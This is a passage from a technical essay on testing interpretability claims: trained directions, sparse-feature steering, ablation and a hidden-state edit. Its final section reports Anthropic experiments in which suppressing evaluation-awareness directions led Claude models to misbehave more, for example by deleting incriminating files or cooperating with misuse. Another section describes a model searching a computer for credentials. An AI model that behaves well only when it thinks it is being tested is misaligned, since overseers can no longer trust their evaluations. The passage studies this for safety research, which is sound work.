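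If θ is the angle between Δ and g, the largest effect that any single direction can have, relative to the whole, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

When Δ and g point the same way, this ratio is 1, so no single direction can have a larger effect than copying the whole activation. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° between Δ and g just before the output. At that angle, the best direction has about 3.3 times the effect of copying the whole activation.

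They tested the theory with distributed alignment search on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The usual training objective rewards a direction for making the desired answer more probable, however probable it already is. At the last activation before the output, patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching the whole input. Directions trained with the usual objective had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. When the researchers restarted from the same initial directions but trained each one to match the effect of switching the input, the median difference from that effect was 3.0%, so the objective had determined the size of the effect.

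Earlier in the network, the usual objective also produced a larger effect than whole-state patching, at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six small models. At 4,300 sites, the trained direction changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the whole input. Much of the excess over whole-state patching depended on attention, since freezing the attention patterns removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

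Difference of means, which involves no such training, stayed close to the standard, with a total effect 0.88 times that of whole-state patching. The average gradient had 0.93 times the effect, and the direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times the effect, as expected from the two-dimensional example. An inflated effect can therefore occur without training, but training with an objective that rewards larger effects is a very effective way to find directions that have one.

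The CausalGym benchmark compares methods for locating linguistic information by how strongly their patches change the output. Distributed alignment search scores highest, with published scores typically two to three times those of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the code had swapped the token positions of the two inputs, which mattered in 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, the scores for difference of means and probes rose to about the level of whole-state patching on those tasks, while distributed alignment search stayed above it. This lead does not show that distributed alignment search locates the information more precisely.

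### A check for trained directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, either alone or together with one other part of the text at the same layer, whichever gives the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of that effect. If it is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the training objective chose.
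3. If whole-state patching has no clear effect but the learned direction does, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention frozen. The table applies this check to a film review that Qwen2.5-0.5B completes with a verdict. The review says the film was sweet and the writer cherished it. The table gives each effect as a multiple of the effect of switching the whole input.

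| Site | Whole state | Trained direction | Trained direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| Last activation before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "sweet", the learned effect is no larger than what the network itself transmits. At "cherished", it is more than eight times as large, and freezing attention removes nearly all of the excess. Whole-state patching shows that "sweet" at layer 8 is more important than "cherished" at layer 10, but a map based only on the trained directions would suggest the reverse.

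The check measures the size of an effect, so it can miss a misleading direction whose effect is the right size. In the three-neuron network described earlier, the direction through the two idle neurons has the same effect as whole-state patching, so it would pass. The reference can also be too low when the network sends information through several parts of the text together.

Applying any of this to steering is an inference, because Tanyel and Ayvaz tested swaps between runs and say their numbers do not carry over to steering. An experimenter can scale a steering vector to any length, so there is no whole-state effect that sets an upper limit on what the vector should do. Their decomposition also does not cover sparse features, because it requires perpendicular parts and the features' decoder directions overlap.

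Training that rewards a change in the output should favour directions to which the output is sensitive, whether or not ordinary inputs move the activation along them. ReFT-r1 and the likelihood-trained vectors of Heyman and Vandeputte learn partly or wholly from such a reward, unlike SAE features and difference-of-means vectors. When ReFT-r1 beats a sparse feature on AxBench, the objective alone could explain the lead, even if ReFT-r1's direction is no closer to one the model uses. Such training doesn't guarantee success, though. The vector with the lowest steering scores on AxBench was trained only to make the positive examples more probable.

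### Features chosen because they steer

Researchers can also select for an effect without training anything, by trying many features and reporting the ones that work. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which the researchers collected the features active across a batch of examples, steered with each one's decoder direction and recorded the best result for each condition. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) mentions other studies that choose features by steering with them. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that most existing work selects and tunes features retrospectively.

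Choosing the feature with the highest steering score is a sensible way to find one that controls the model's behavior well. If the effect holds up on new prompts, it also shows that a feature with the desired effect exists. Without that test, the best result will look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 features all have a true steering score of 0.2, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest measured score will be about 0.52 on average, but the same feature will score about 0.2 when measured again.

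Retesting a selected feature on new prompts corrects its score but doesn't show that the feature is typical. If 20 of the 1,000 features really score 0.8, a search will find them and a second test will confirm their scores. The other 980 are still poor at steering, which readers can't tell from a paper that reports only the best few. To learn about sparse features in general, readers need to know how many features the researchers tried and how they chose them.

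A better filter also raises the average steering score by selecting better features, without changing how well any feature steers. Liu and colleagues plotted the average score against the share of features kept, and the area under the curve was 30.5% larger for their filter than for the output-score filter.

Selecting features before any steering avoids part of this problem, because the measured outcome can't determine the choice of feature. *Look Before You Steer* tries to predict how much unwanted change steering a feature will cause from the arrangement of the SAE's decoder directions, on the grounds that a push along one feature is never perfectly targeted. A successful prediction would still be evidence about controlling the model with a feature, not about how the model uses that feature when it isn't steered.

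Jørgensen and Hansen provide the best evidence that steering success isn't merely a product of selection. Steering performance fell only modestly when they selected features only by their activity on Stack Exchange posts, without using the output score in their labelling pipeline.

This result is stronger evidence than a collection of successful examples, because a label based on the feature's activity correctly predicted what the feature would do. It is not wholly independent of steering results, because Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted two settings of the pipeline by hand to improve the concept ratings of steered texts. However, they used only layer 32 and seven of the eleven forums for this tuning, so good results at layer 17 cannot come from settings fitted to that layer.

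The features were also far from a random sample. The pipeline chose at most 50 matches for each of eleven forums, so it selected no more than 550 features per layer from a dictionary of about 131,000, or 0.4%. All of them closely tracked a topic common enough to have at least 50 tagged posts. The result supports the claim that, in Gemma-2-9B, features that closely track a common topic tend to steer towards it. This is a stronger claim than that a few good features exist, but the result provides little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

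### What a loss counts against

A poor score on a benchmark like AxBench is direct evidence against using sparse features to control a model. Someone who wants a model to write about a topic should usually begin with a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend SAEs, call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production. A poor score also counts against the feature's label, at least as a description of what the feature does to the output.

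A steering benchmark score is only indirect evidence of how well the dictionary describes the model. Suppose that features the model uses pass a steering test 50% of the time, and features it does not use pass 30% of the time. If a feature is initially as likely to be used as not, a failure lowers the probability that it is used to 42% and a success raises it to 63%, so neither result is strong evidence. Testing 500 features helps less than 500 independent tests would, because the failures often share a cause, such as poor labels, a strict judge, or steering at every token.

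A dictionary might also represent a concept through several narrow features that work together. Steering with any one of them would do badly, even if the whole set described the model's processing accurately. Or an SAE could contain a few features that steer very well among thousands that correspond to nothing the model uses, and a benchmark restricted to those few would make the whole dictionary look good. The experiments with artificial activations described earlier are more direct evidence about dictionaries than any steering score, because the researchers knew which directions the SAE should have found. Most SAE designs recovered fewer than a tenth of them.

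## Which tests show that a model naturally uses a feature?

Evidence that a model naturally uses a feature has to come from the feature's ordinary activations, or from edits that stay close to them. The table lists six tests that meet this requirement to different degrees, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a positive result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering within the feature's natural range | The effect appears only at extreme activations | Whether the feature matters where the model activates it |
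| Comparison with other directions of equal size | Any push of that size would do the same | Whether the push takes a side channel |
| Ablation where the feature is active | The feature makes no difference in ordinary runs | What information the feature carries |
| Swapping the feature's value between runs | The feature's ordinary variation makes no difference | Whether the swap creates an unnatural combination |
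| Tracing the components that respond to the feature | The edit works through parts of the model that normally ignore the feature | Whether those components use it as the label suggests |
| Checking that the consequence changes with the context | The edit merely favours a fixed answer | Whether the same holds for other tasks |

A feature can fail an easier test and pass a harder one. For example, the copying features in Gemma-2-2B have no consistent effect on the output, but they matter when ablated together.

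### Steering at natural strength

An experimenter who wanted to steer the Golden Gate Bridge feature at natural strength would first record its activation on ordinary texts about the bridge. Suppose the activation usually lies between 5 and 30. The experimenter would then set the feature to values in that range on a text about another bridge, but only at tokens where a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge would activate it. If the output shifts at 5 and shifts further at 30, the effect can't depend on an extreme activation. The function vectors in Qwen and Llama failed a test of this kind because they had almost no effect at natural size.

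The range of steering strengths matters because weak and strong steering along the same direction can have opposite effects. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes steering with a sparse feature for unsafe and risky code on a transcript in which the model searches a computer for credentials. Turning the feature down made the model drop the search and pursue its task by ordinary means. Turning it up moderately also reduced the search, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, turning it up moderately made a harmful action more common, but stronger steering led mostly to refusals. Anthropic explains these results by proposing that the feature represents both the risky action and its bad connotations.

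The comparison directions should have the same source and length as the steering direction. In the rotation experiments, models responded more strongly to difference-of-means vectors than to sparse features. Random sparse features are therefore a fair control for a sparse feature but a lenient one for a difference-of-means vector. If researchers trained the steering direction to change the output, they can also compare its effect with that of patching the whole state at the same site.

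### Removing a feature where it is active

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used ablation to find the sparse features behind a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements on topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". At layer 20, one direction separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Removing that direction from the activations flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model depends on it in this setting.

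The researchers then used an SAE with 16,384 features to look for the features responsible for this effect. They ranked the features by how closely each decoder direction aligned with the truth direction, and separately by how sensitive the choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. They also trained a selection method to pick the features that best reproduced the truth direction's reading on real activations, without using the model's answers. This method accounts for how active each feature is as well as its direction.

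| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that best reproduced its reading | 17.6% |
| 16 features that ranked high on both alignment and sensitivity | 12.1% |
| 16 features with the closest alignment | 6–7% |
| 16 features with the highest sensitivity | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | less than 1% |

Sixteen features that ranked high on both lists recovered two-thirds of the whole direction's effect. Ablating the 16 most closely aligned features removed more of the residual stream's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7%) but flipped only about half as many answers, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the result. Ablating the most aligned features also shifted the truth direction's reading more, so choosing features by alignment alone would have picked ones that mostly affect the measurement rather than the model's behaviour.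 Every answer was still a valid "True" or "False", so the ablations did not simply break the model.

The features on both lists had an advantage, because the sensitivity ranking uses the same output that the ablation is meant to change. In a check with separate statements for ranking and ablation, ablating 28 such features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for 28 features that ranked high only on alignment. The trained selection doesn't have this problem, because it never used the model's answers, and it nearly matched the whole direction. This is good evidence that a small set of sparse features contributes to the model's behaviour in ordinary runs.

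It is less clear that these features represent truth. In one test, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Ablating the 16 features on both lists changed 86 of those answers to "False" and 4 of the 90 "False" answers to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features evidently support the answer "True", but they might do so without representing whether the statement is true. Repeating the ablation with an instruction to answer honestly could separate these possibilities. If the features represent the truth of a statement, ablating them on true statements should make the model answer "True" less often when told to be honest and "False" less often when told to deceive. If they only promote the word "True", the model should answer "True" less often under both instructions.

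In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed methods for finding circuits, which are networks of sparse features that together produce a behaviour. They also developed an application called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the features behind a classifier's decisions and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. This improved how well a classifier generalised. Suppose a classifier meant to recognise professions has come to rely on gendered words. Ablating a gender feature would then improve its accuracy on people whose gender is unusual for their profession. The improvement would be evidence that the classifier had used the feature. It would also be some evidence that the feature's label is correct, because the person chose the feature by what it appeared to represent.

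### Testing what the feature tells later layers

Swapping a feature's value between runs tests what information the feature provides, because the other run's content determines how the output should change. Tracing then identifies which components respond to the change, usually by disabling them one at a time and checking whether the effect disappears.

The test that is hardest to pass by accident is to make the same edit in different contexts. Suppose a prompt mentions an unnamed bridge, and the experimenter raises the Golden Gate Bridge feature to an ordinary level at that token. If later layers use the feature as a mention of that bridge, the model should answer "orange" when asked the bridge's colour, "San Francisco" when asked which city is at its southern end, and "1937" when asked what year it opened. Adding a vector that only makes a few related words more likely would not produce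 the right answer to each question.

### A hidden bit that the model uses

The state-tracking experiment by Shih and colleagues includes all of these checks. In one version of their task, the states behave like the eight quaternions ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, and each move multiplies the current state on the left by ±i or ±j. Starting from 1, the move i followed by j gives j·i = −k, while j followed by i gives i·j = k. The model can tell from a tally of the moves whether the state is ±1, ±i, ±j or ±k, but it has to follow their order to get the sign, which is the hidden bit. A second version uses the symmetries of a square, where a different rule updates the bit.

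The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state after every move, using one arbitrary token for the visible part and another for the hidden bit. They then edited the layer 12 activation at the hidden-bit token, shifting it by the average difference in activation between the bit's two values. The edit stayed within a 16-dimensional subspace that they had built from differences of means, not from an SAE, and it left the written token unchanged. If the written state is k, the edit should make the model continue as if it were −k, so the next move i should give i·(−k) = j instead of i·k = −j.

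The agreement rates mentioned earlier are for this next sign. They were 80% in the quaternion version and 91% in the other version, against about 2% for comparison edits.

Two further controls tested whether the edit had supplied a state or merely an answer.

- **Swapping the move:** From the same edited state −k, the move i leads to a plus sign, and the move j leads to j·(−k) = −i, with a minus sign. The model chose the sign that fitted the actual move more often than the sign that fitted the other move, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the other.
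- **Conflicting continuation:** The researchers copied in the activation from a real run that had reached the edited state, but where the next sign differed from the one that the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases, respectively, and the other run's continuation in the rest. A single natural activation therefore worked about as well as the edit built from averages.

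The result also held in a second model, Mistral-7B, where agreement with the edited state was 93% and 94%. The margins in the two controls were between 84 and 89 points.

The hidden bit was perfectly readable at the edited token even without this training, because the bit is written in the token. But editing it had no effect beyond chance in the original Qwen model or in one fine-tuned only on final answers. Testing only whether the bit was readable would have shown no difference between the three models. In the quaternion version, those other two models apparently didn't compute the next sign, so an edit had little to change.

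Shih and colleagues also traced how the hidden bit affects the next sign. In the quaternion version, most of the edit's effect passed through one attention connection in layer 22, from the token with the current sign to the position where the model predicts the next one. Disabling this connection removed 94% of the effect, and restoring it brought the effect back. Disabling a similar connection from the visible part of the state made almost no difference.

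A function vector for the quaternion task worked nearly as well as the edit, producing the intended next state in 64% of cases. But at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that carries the hidden bit, so most of the vector did not directly change that bit. Later layers may have converted part of the vector into the right form, though the experiment did not test this. The outputs alone could suggest that both interventions changed the model's record of the state.

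This is strong evidence of natural use, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers edited a state that they had trained the models to write down, and they knew the correct rule for every move. The experiment shows that a direction can pass these tests, but not how many sparse features in an ordinary language model would.

### How ablation can mislead

Ablating a feature can have little effect even when the model naturally uses it, because other mechanisms can compensate. When Shih and colleagues disabled the connection in layer 22 on unedited runs, the model still gave the correct next sign about 80% of the time, so it evidently had other ways to determine the sign. In the version based on a square, no single connection accounted for more than 24% of the edit's effect, but disabling four together removed 68.7%, more than the sum of their separate effects. Ablating a group of related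 features is therefore a better test than ablating each one alone.

Ablating more features does not always change more answers, though. Tiwari and colleagues ablated features that appeared on both of their lists. The effect peaked at 96 features, which flipped 31% of answers. Ablating all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. A small effect can therefore come from a group of features that each influence the answer but partly cancel each other out.

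Ablation can also move activations outside their natural distribution. Zero is an ordinary value for most sparse features, but setting one feature to zero can create a combination that doesn't occur naturally. If a general bridge feature is active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge feature is, removing only the general one leaves an activation that no text would produce. Replacing the feature's value with its value on a closely matched text reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Tiwari and colleagues checked that their ablations left next-token probabilities largely intact. This check can detect general damage, but the answers that flip could still result from a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

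Errors in the SAE's reconstruction can distort the comparison too. Suppose the right answer scores 5 in the original run, 4 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and 3.5 when the experimenter also removes the feature. Comparing the last run with the first would suggest that the feature has an effect of 1.5, although removing it lowers the score by only 0.5. Hoang and colleagues avoid this by using the reconstruction in both runs. Tiwari and colleagues subtracted the features' contributions from the original activation, which keeps the reconstruction error in place. Both methods measure the feature's own contribution, but neither removes information about the same concept that the SAE failed to capture. The model may still use that information after the ablation, which makes the concept seem less important than it is.

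### Evaluation awareness in Claude

Developers test their models in scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. A model may represent such a scenario as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves well partly for that reason, the results may not carry over to real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to measure this effect with steering.

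Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared feature activations early and late in the final stages of training. On several sets of test scenarios, features related to fake or fictional content were among those whose activations increased most. On ordinary documents, feature activations hardly changed.

They then chose fourteen directions to steer against:

- four sparse features from this comparison, such as "fake or suspicious content"
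- six other sparse features, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream"
- four vectors built by subtracting activations on pairs of short prompts, such as one that announces a fictional scenario and one that announces a real scenario

In the main experiment, the researchers subtracted one direction at a time at every token, in 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. Without steering, the model remarked on being tested in more than 80% of the scenarios and never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the fourteen directions made these remarks less common. The model misbehaved in 8–9% of scenarios with the directions that had the largest effect, and in either none or 1–5% with most of the others. Ten random sparse features of the same length as the chosen ones reduced the remarks less and led to no misbehaviour.

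The experiment therefore includes the second test in the table, and the strongest results pass it. If the true rate were close to zero, as it seems to be for the random features, eight cases in 100 would be very unlikely by chance, but one or two would be weak evidence. The control suits the sparse features better than it suits the four vectors from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not give those vectors the same length. Claude Mythos Preview's system card describes a better control for vectors of this kind, which do not come from an SAE. Anthropic compared three vectors from pairs of prompts about testing, monitoring and behaving differently when observed with vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Subtracting the three vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with people trying to misuse the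 model, while the neutral vectors had smaller effects or no clear effect.

The effect also depended on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, which is only one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains some but not all of the model's good behaviour.

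These results show that the chosen directions can influence misbehaviour in ways that random ones do not. They are weaker evidence that the model normally relies on those directions, because subtracting a fixed amount at every token steers the model rather than ablating the feature. Where a feature is inactive, the subtraction pushes it to a negative value that the encoder can never produce. Ablating the feature, or swapping in its value from a similar situation in real use, would be a more direct test. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, while the steered model deleted them. This suggests that evaluation awareness can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't express it. But the steered model also skipped its usual reasoning about the decision, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have impaired that reasoning.

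We also don't know whether the directions represent being tested. Anthropic thought it less likely that they combine evaluation awareness with good or bad behaviour, because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features are about ethics. This argument is reasonable for the prompt pairs but less convincing for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which makes words like "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, suppressing this feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. Across the directions tested there, the increases were mostly in following harmful instructions or going along with leading scenarios. We would expect the same result if the feature normally helps the model recognise a dubious request, whether or not the request is part of a test.

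Researchers could help separate these explanations by making the same dubious request in a scenario that the model represents as real. If the feature only indicates that the situation is a test, suppressing it there should make little difference. If it indicates that the request is suspicious, suppressing it should still make the model more compliant.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a system that translates activations into plain language without steering the model. In one long simulated conversation, the translations suggested that the model represented the exchange as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. The model behaved well throughout. If the translations are accurate, the activations contained this information, but without an intervention we can't tell whether it influenced the model's behaviour.
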